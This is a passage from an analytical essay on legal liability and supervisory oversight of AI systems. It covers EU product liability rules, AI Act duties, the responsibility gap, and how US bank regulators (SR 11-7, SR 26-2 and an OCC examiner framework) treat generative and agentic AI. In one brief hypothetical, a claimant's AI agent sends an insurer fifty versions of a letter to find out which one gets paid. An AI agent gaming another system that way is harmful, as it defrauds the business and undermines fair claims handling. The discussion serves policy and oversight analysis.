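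Invented citations are also easier to catch in a legal brief than bad judgement. Hicks describes research in which strong models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up. Every case cited in such a brief can be real, and only a lawyer who knows the client will notice the mistake. A court is unlikely to sanction anyone for such a concession. The client might sue for malpractice, but would have to show that no competent lawyer would have made it.

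### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has settled by legislation that software, including AI systems, is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Products released by then stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification after that date, for example through an update, counts as a new release. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

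Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. So a system can work as its developers intended and still be defective. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, the effect of any ability to keep learning after release, and when the product left the manufacturer's control. That moment can come long after the sale if the manufacturer supplies updates. A person isn't entitled to expect perfection, but the directive doesn't specify what failure rate they should expect from a chatbot that gives advice about ceilings.

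A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Several rules make this easier:

- If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets.
- If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction.
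- If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

The defendant can rebut each presumption, but the policyholder could ask for the prompt, the retrieved guidance and the test results, and an insurer that had kept no such records would have little evidence for a rebuttal. The sub-postmasters in the Horizon cases lacked this kind of disclosure, although their cases were criminal.

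A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. Suppliers of language models may find this defence hard to use, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than on what the supplier tested, and the tendency of models to give bad advice confidently is widely known.

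The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and loss of private property or data. Purely financial loss and discrimination are not enough on their own. The policyholder could therefore claim for her broken arm, but the bicycle claimant couldn't use the directive to recover her refused payment, and Mobley couldn't have used it at all. Many judgement-like outputs, such as decisions on loans, jobs and claims, cause these excluded kinds of harm.

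The EU's new product liability directive leaves open whether wrong advice can make an AI system a defective product. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that wrong advice in a newspaper doesn't make the newspaper a defective product (*Krone*, C-65/20). The recitals of the new directive, which guide its interpretation, exclude information from the meaning of "product" but include AI systems. No court has yet decided whether generated advice is information or the behaviour of software. The second reading seems better to me in principle, since nobody would publish the advice as information unless the software had first produced it.

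In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced an AI system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. This would have helped the sixty customers who may have been harmed by the outdated guideline. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. National law therefore still mostly governs fault, financial loss and causation.

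### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act divides preventive work between the provider, which supplies a system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the main duties are:

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Manage risks, test the system and document it | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
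| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Check that the system conforms before selling it | Make sure the input data it controls suits the purpose |
| Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | Monitor its use, suspend it if it presents a risk, and tell the provider |

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that rents a general chatbot and instructs it to rank applicants could therefore become a provider. It may lack the documents a provider needs, although since August 2025 companies that supply general-purpose models have had to give information to those who build on them.

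The act's bans on certain uses have applied since 2 February 2025, and most of its general provisions since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties in the table, like Articles 12 and 14, start on the postponed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Breaking these duties can lead to fines, but the act gives an injured person no general right to compensation. A breach can still support a claim under other laws. Under the Product Liability Directive, a breach of mandatory safety requirements can create a presumption that the product was defective, and a national court might treat a deployer's breach as evidence of negligence. Claimants can't rely on a breach of the high-risk duties until those duties start, so their postponement also delays some of the help that claimants would get from the directive.

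### The responsibility gap

All these routes concern who pays. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias asked instead who deserves blame. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they control it, which requires being able to predict, at least roughly, what it will do. Matthias argued that the maker of a machine that learns may be unable in principle to predict its behaviour, because nobody writes the rules it follows and those rules can change in use. It would then be unfair to hold the maker responsible for that behaviour. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harm for which nobody is responsible under the traditional concepts.

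The argument seems to apply to this policyholder because, although Version B doesn't learn while it works, nobody could have predicted that it would tell her to wait. Its weak point is that it depends on predicting this particular answer. An insurer that tests its system can foresee that a certain share of answers about ceilings will be bad, and negligence law generally requires no more foresight than that. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a paraffin lamp left at an open manhole exploded and burned a boy. The House of Lords held the defendants liable because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

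We can often hold people responsible for the decision to deploy. An executive who accepts a known failure rate on dangerous questions, with no human check, has chosen to take that risk, even though she didn't choose who would be harmed. But if an insurer tested its system thoroughly, added sensible checks and found that the system gave better advice than its staff, deploying it was reasonable, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for the remaining errors. The same is true of a surgeon whose patient suffers a known complication after a well-performed operation, and we don't usually conclude from such cases that medicine has a responsibility gap.

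Matthias's argument is strongest when nobody could have foreseen the kind of failure. When such systems were new, an insurer could reasonably have failed to suspect that Version B treated badly spelled letters less generously. It has less excuse once researchers have published tests for finding such faults. The responsibility gap should therefore narrow as people learn how these systems fail, and widen again whenever a new kind of system arrives.

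Strict liability deals with compensation in the remaining cases. The manufacturer or user of the system pays, even if no one was careless, because it profits from the activity, can insure against the risk and can raise its prices to cover it. Strict liability does not settle who is to blame. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), worries that people who have suffered harm want someone to punish and may settle on a scapegoat if no one deserves it, and the adjuster who approved the letter is the obvious candidate.

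### Is a model like an employee?

Employers are already liable for employees' judgements that they couldn't predict. Under vicarious liability, an insurer is liable if an adjuster negligently harms a customer's interests in the course of her work, even if the insurer chose, trained and supervised her well. It seems natural to hold the insurer liable for Version B in the same way. Rivers came close to this approach when he treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada.

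The analogy holds well for who should pay first. In both cases the insurer chooses whom or what to use, decides which work to hand over, profits from it and can limit the damage. The customer, who has no say in any of this, can sue the company she dealt with, which can then try to recover the money from others.

The employee analogy holds less well for deciding when the insurer should pay. Vicarious liability usually requires that the employee herself did something wrong in law, and a model can't be negligent because it has no legal duties. Ryan Abbott suggested a way round this in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). Where a computer does a person's job, a court could compare what the computer did with what a reasonable person would have done, and ignore the computer's design. Under this test, the policyholder in Version B would not have to argue about training data. The test would not help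 her if a reasonable surveyor might also have told her to wait. Employers answer only for negligent judgements, so a faithful version of the analogy would leave many losses from wrong but defensible outputs uncompensated.

An adjuster also has personal reasons to be careful, since she can lose her job or her reputation, and in many countries an injured customer can sue her. None of this applies to a model, so only the companies involved have an incentive to prevent its errors. A small insurer could also owe more than it has if a faulty update reaches thousands of customers in a week.

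It is also unclear who the employer would be. The insurer trains its adjusters and can ask them what they were thinking, but it rents Version B from a company that can change it overnight. In this respect the model is more like a worker from an outside contractor, and companies are often not liable for the negligence of independent contractors. An insurer that relied on this comparison could send the policyholder to the supplier, but she has no contract with the supplier, and its terms disclaim the accuracy of the advice.

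## How US bank supervisors separate software, models and generative AI

Bank supervisors can inspect a company's controls before a system harms anyone, whereas a court usually considers the system afterwards. US supervisors have put in writing which controls they think different systems need. Three federal agencies share the work: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; the Federal Reserve, the central bank; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. They don't supervise insurers, but if a large national bank ran the claims desk, the agencies' guidance on models since April 2026 would cover its fraud score but not its rule engine or its language model.

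### The 2011 guidance, applied to the fraud score

Model risk management is the term banks use for how they validate, monitor and govern quantitative models. It owes much to SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, connects the practice with the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how far losses would move together under extreme stress, and too few independent people questioned them.

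The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to data and produces quantitative estimates, a definition the fraud score clearly meets. The inputs may be an expert's opinions, but the output must be quantitative.

To validate the model, the bank would first examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense. A validator would ask why the analyst chose the size of the claim and the age of the policy as inputs, and what research or data supports the choice. She would then compare the scores with what actually happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. One form is back-testing, which uses data from a period the analyst did not use to build the model. If he fitted it to claims from 2023 to 2025, she could test it on 1,000 claims from 2026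 with scores near 0.07. Chance alone would rarely take the number of frauds above 86, so if she finds 120, the bank should adjust or rebuild the model. The bank should also keep checking whether changes in products, customers or markets affect the score.

The underlying principle is "effective challenge", in which informed people with no stake in the model look for its weaknesses and get them fixed. According to the Federal Reserve, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch lacks the right incentive, even if she knows statistics well. SR 11-7 also called for a review of every model at least once a year.

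### What the agencies left out in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance now defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory underlying its design or use. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions, often in several steps) as "novel and rapidly evolving". Traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic stay in scope.

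At the claims desk, the line would run like this:

| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, the rule engine | No | It follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them |
| The fraud score | Yes | It is a statistical model that produces an estimate |
| The rule that sends scores above 0.3 to an investigator | Probably, as part of the fraud model | It is a fixed rule, but its use depends on a statistical estimate |
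| A language model that reads the letter and estimates the chance of fraud | No | It is generative |
| Version B, the language model that recommends payment or refusal | No | It is generative |

The fourth row is the oddest because the guidance would not cover a language model that replaced the bank's regression, even if both gave a claim a score of 0.07 and the bank used the score in the same way. The agencies' reason for the exclusion is that the technology is new and changing. For this system, the exclusion can't rest on the output being impossible to check, since a validator could back-test either score in the same way.

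Version B differs more from a traditional model, because its output is a recommendation in words. It might have fallen outside SR 11-7 as well, although the software calculates a probability for every word. But in 2011 the agencies wrote that more qualitative approaches outside the definition "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". In 2026 they left more to the bank, writing that its own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for systems outside the guidance.

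The agencies also relaxed the guidance for models that remain in scope. They dropped the annual review, so the timing of validation now depends on the model and how often it changes. If the business need is urgent, a bank can use a model before validating it, provided it pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers extra controls. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

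The guidance is not enforceable. A bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it, but the agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. For example, to object to a bank's failure to back-test its fraud score, an examiner would need to argue that relying on an untested score was unsafe, perhaps because the bank had paid many fraudulent claims.

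In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including the generative and agentic AI that the guidance left out. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

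### How well the old checks fit Version B

The American Banker article argues that regulators were right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models, but that not replacing it was dangerous. The old framework fitted worse for some checks than for others.

Version B's conceptual soundness is hard to assess because nobody chose its inputs one by one and the bank can't examine the supplier's training data. The Federal Reserve now accepts that, for some models, comparing them with other models may be more practical than evaluating their theory. The bank could do this with Version B, although two language models may make the same mistakes.

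Outcomes analysis doesn't work for the stolen bicycle because there is no later outcome to compare with, but it does work for some of Version B's output. For example, the bank can check a statement that a customer has made two earlier claims.

Effective challenge works almost the same way for generative AI as for conventional models. An independent reviewer can plant errors, dispute the rubric and ask why the test set contains only two shed claims. She needs the same authority to delay a launch as she would for a fraud model.

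SR 11-7 also covered cases where a bank couldn't use an important validation tool, for example because it lacked data. It advised the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform senior management of them, and compensate by restricting how staff use the model or by also relying on other methods. This advice is still sensible for Version B.

### Criticism and the case for waiting

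By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. The American Banker article had predicted such questions, including how a bank monitors and tests its agents and who challenges them. It warned that banks would have to answer the questions, though they were free to choose their answers. It also pointed out that SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator, whereas several agents may work on one process and pass errors to one another. At the claims desk, one agent might misread the date of loss, a second might therefore conclude that the policy had lapsed, and a third might write the refusal.

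Others wanted more from the government. In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of risks that AI creates (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). If so, better guidance for examiners would help less than it should, because they also need to be able to act on what they find.

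The case for waiting is that the technology may change too quickly for any definition to stay accurate. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, and detailed guidance on the chatbots of 2023 would be of little use to a bank whose agents now send payments. A poor standard could also lead banks to spend money on paperwork that doesn't reduce errors. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance as making room for responsible innovation. Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators had signalled that the speed of progress made definitive guidance impractical, but that banks still had to face the risks.

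That argument supports writing general guidance and revising it often, but it is a weaker reason to write nothing, because banks were already using these systems. Under the agencies' own principles, a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it, which is another reason to provide guidance. Because the April guidance was not enforceable, the exclusion mainly left banks without a reference. Smaller banks probably needed one more, since a bank with a large validation team could write its own standard.

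Harker (2026) argued in September, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, that examiners already had some of the tools they needed. The OCC took a similar view in November when it addressed the excluded systems.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), issued on 4 November 2026, provides a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI, which the OCC now calls super intelligence (SI). The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because its April bulletin covers other models. The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. If Version B wrongly refuses claims, for example, the bank has a familiar compliance or operational problem to which SI has contributed.

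The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. Human review and cybersecurity each come under two of them. The examples in the last column apply the pillars to Version B:

| Pillar | Components | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Version B may recommend payments but not send them |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The bank ranks house fires above bicycles |
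| Control | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | An adjuster approves every large refusal |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human review; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | A named executive sees the failure rate each month |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Staff rehearse suspending the desk and taking over its work |
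| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Auditors check that adjusters really catch planted errors |

The OCC also provides an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank might consider, including the consequence of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers, the system's autonomy and the breadth of the system's permissions.

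These factors can conflict. Reversibility is a reason to check payments more closely than refusals, because the bank can reverse a wrong refusal by paying later but may never recover a payment to a fraudster. The effect on customers is a reason to check refusals more closely, because a family whose house has burned down may not be able to wait for a reversal. Someone at the bank has to decide which factor matters more.

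The OCC regards some principles of model risk management as instructive for validating these systems. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to the potential consequences, the rate of change, nondeterminism, and reliance on third-party or continuously changing models.

- Because outputs vary, the validator would run each test claim several times and report a failure rate with a margin of error.
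- Because the system changes quickly, the bank would revalidate it after each change that matters. Anthropic made its three harmful changes to Claude Code within about six weeks in 2026, and an annual review could have missed all of them.
- Because the model comes from a supplier, the bank would test it from the outside and ask for notice of updates.

The reviewers' independence could also vary. A colleague might test a small prompt edit the same afternoon, while validators outside the claims department would review a proposal to let Version B send payments.

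The OCC also wants examiners to look beyond average performance. Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover both averages and rare events that could cause material harm, so a weekly failure rate alone would not be enough for the house fires. Resilience arrangements may also cover outside agents that deal with the bank. For example, a claimant's own AI agent might send the desk fifty versions of the same letter to see which one it pays.

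Much of the framework lists things a bank "may" or "could" do. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, and that the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. It therefore prescribes no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of test runs. Banks will probably study it anyway, because it shows what an examiner might ask. The OCC used SI to help prepare the document and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

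The framework is also meant only for the OCC's own examiners. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September, so two banks with the same claims desk could face different examinations.

### Grading oversight by consequence

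In April, the agencies based their distinctions mainly on technology. In November, the OCC suggested that a bank could rank its uses of SI by their potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how far the system acts in place of a person) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

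This is a serious challenge to any scheme that gives AI more oversight than conventional software. Suppose Version A sends payments itself, and an engineer's mistake makes it pay 200 claims a week that it should refuse, at an average of $900 each. The bank loses $180,000 a week until somebody notices. A language model summarises 4,000 claim files a week for adjusters and gets 320 of them wrong. If an adjuster notices each error and spends ten minutes correcting it, at $45 an hour, the errors cost $2,400 a week. The language model fails more often, but an adjuster handles each error before it can affect a customer.

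The bank can't rank the two systems properly by looking only at how bad a failure would be. If the fault in Version A occurs once in ten years and lasts two weeks, it costs an average of $36,000 a year, whereas the faulty summaries cost about $125,000. The bank might still reasonably put tighter controls on Version A, because it could lose $360,000 in two weeks and a daily cap on payments would be a cheap way to limit the loss. The technology affects how often failures happen and how well the bank can estimate their frequency before launch.

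The technology also determines which controls work. Potential harm is a good guide to how much effort the bank should put into oversight, but to choose among unit tests, repeated runs and rubrics, the bank also has to know whether a written rule defines what is correct.

Version A might also fall outside both documents. The April guidance excludes it as rule-based software, and it may not count as AI, since the statute the OCC cites for its definition describes systems that use model inference. The OCC still expects banks to conduct all their activities safely, whether the technology is old or new. But a bank that looked for risky systems only in its model and AI inventories could overlook the program that pays the claims.

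Giving Version B a lower risk rating because adjusters approve its letters would also give the bank an incentive to add a quick approval step and call it oversight. Ben Green's objection to human review of government algorithms applies here. Before accepting the lower rating, an examiner could reasonably ask how many planted errors the adjusters catch. A drafting assistant can gain influence without any change to the software if staff stop reading its drafts carefully.

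Finally, ranking each use separately can hide a risk that many uses share. The bank might rely on one rented model for claims letters, customer emails, file summaries and a dozen other tasks, each with a low rating. One faulty update could then disrupt all of them in the same week. The agencies consider it sound practice to assess the aggregate risk of traditional models, including reliance on common data and methods. The OCC says it does not require banks to aggregate risk for SI, although a bank may consider interdependencies when classifying a use and include concentrations in its internal reports. If the bank listed the uses that depend on each supplier's model, it would at least know what to retest after an update.
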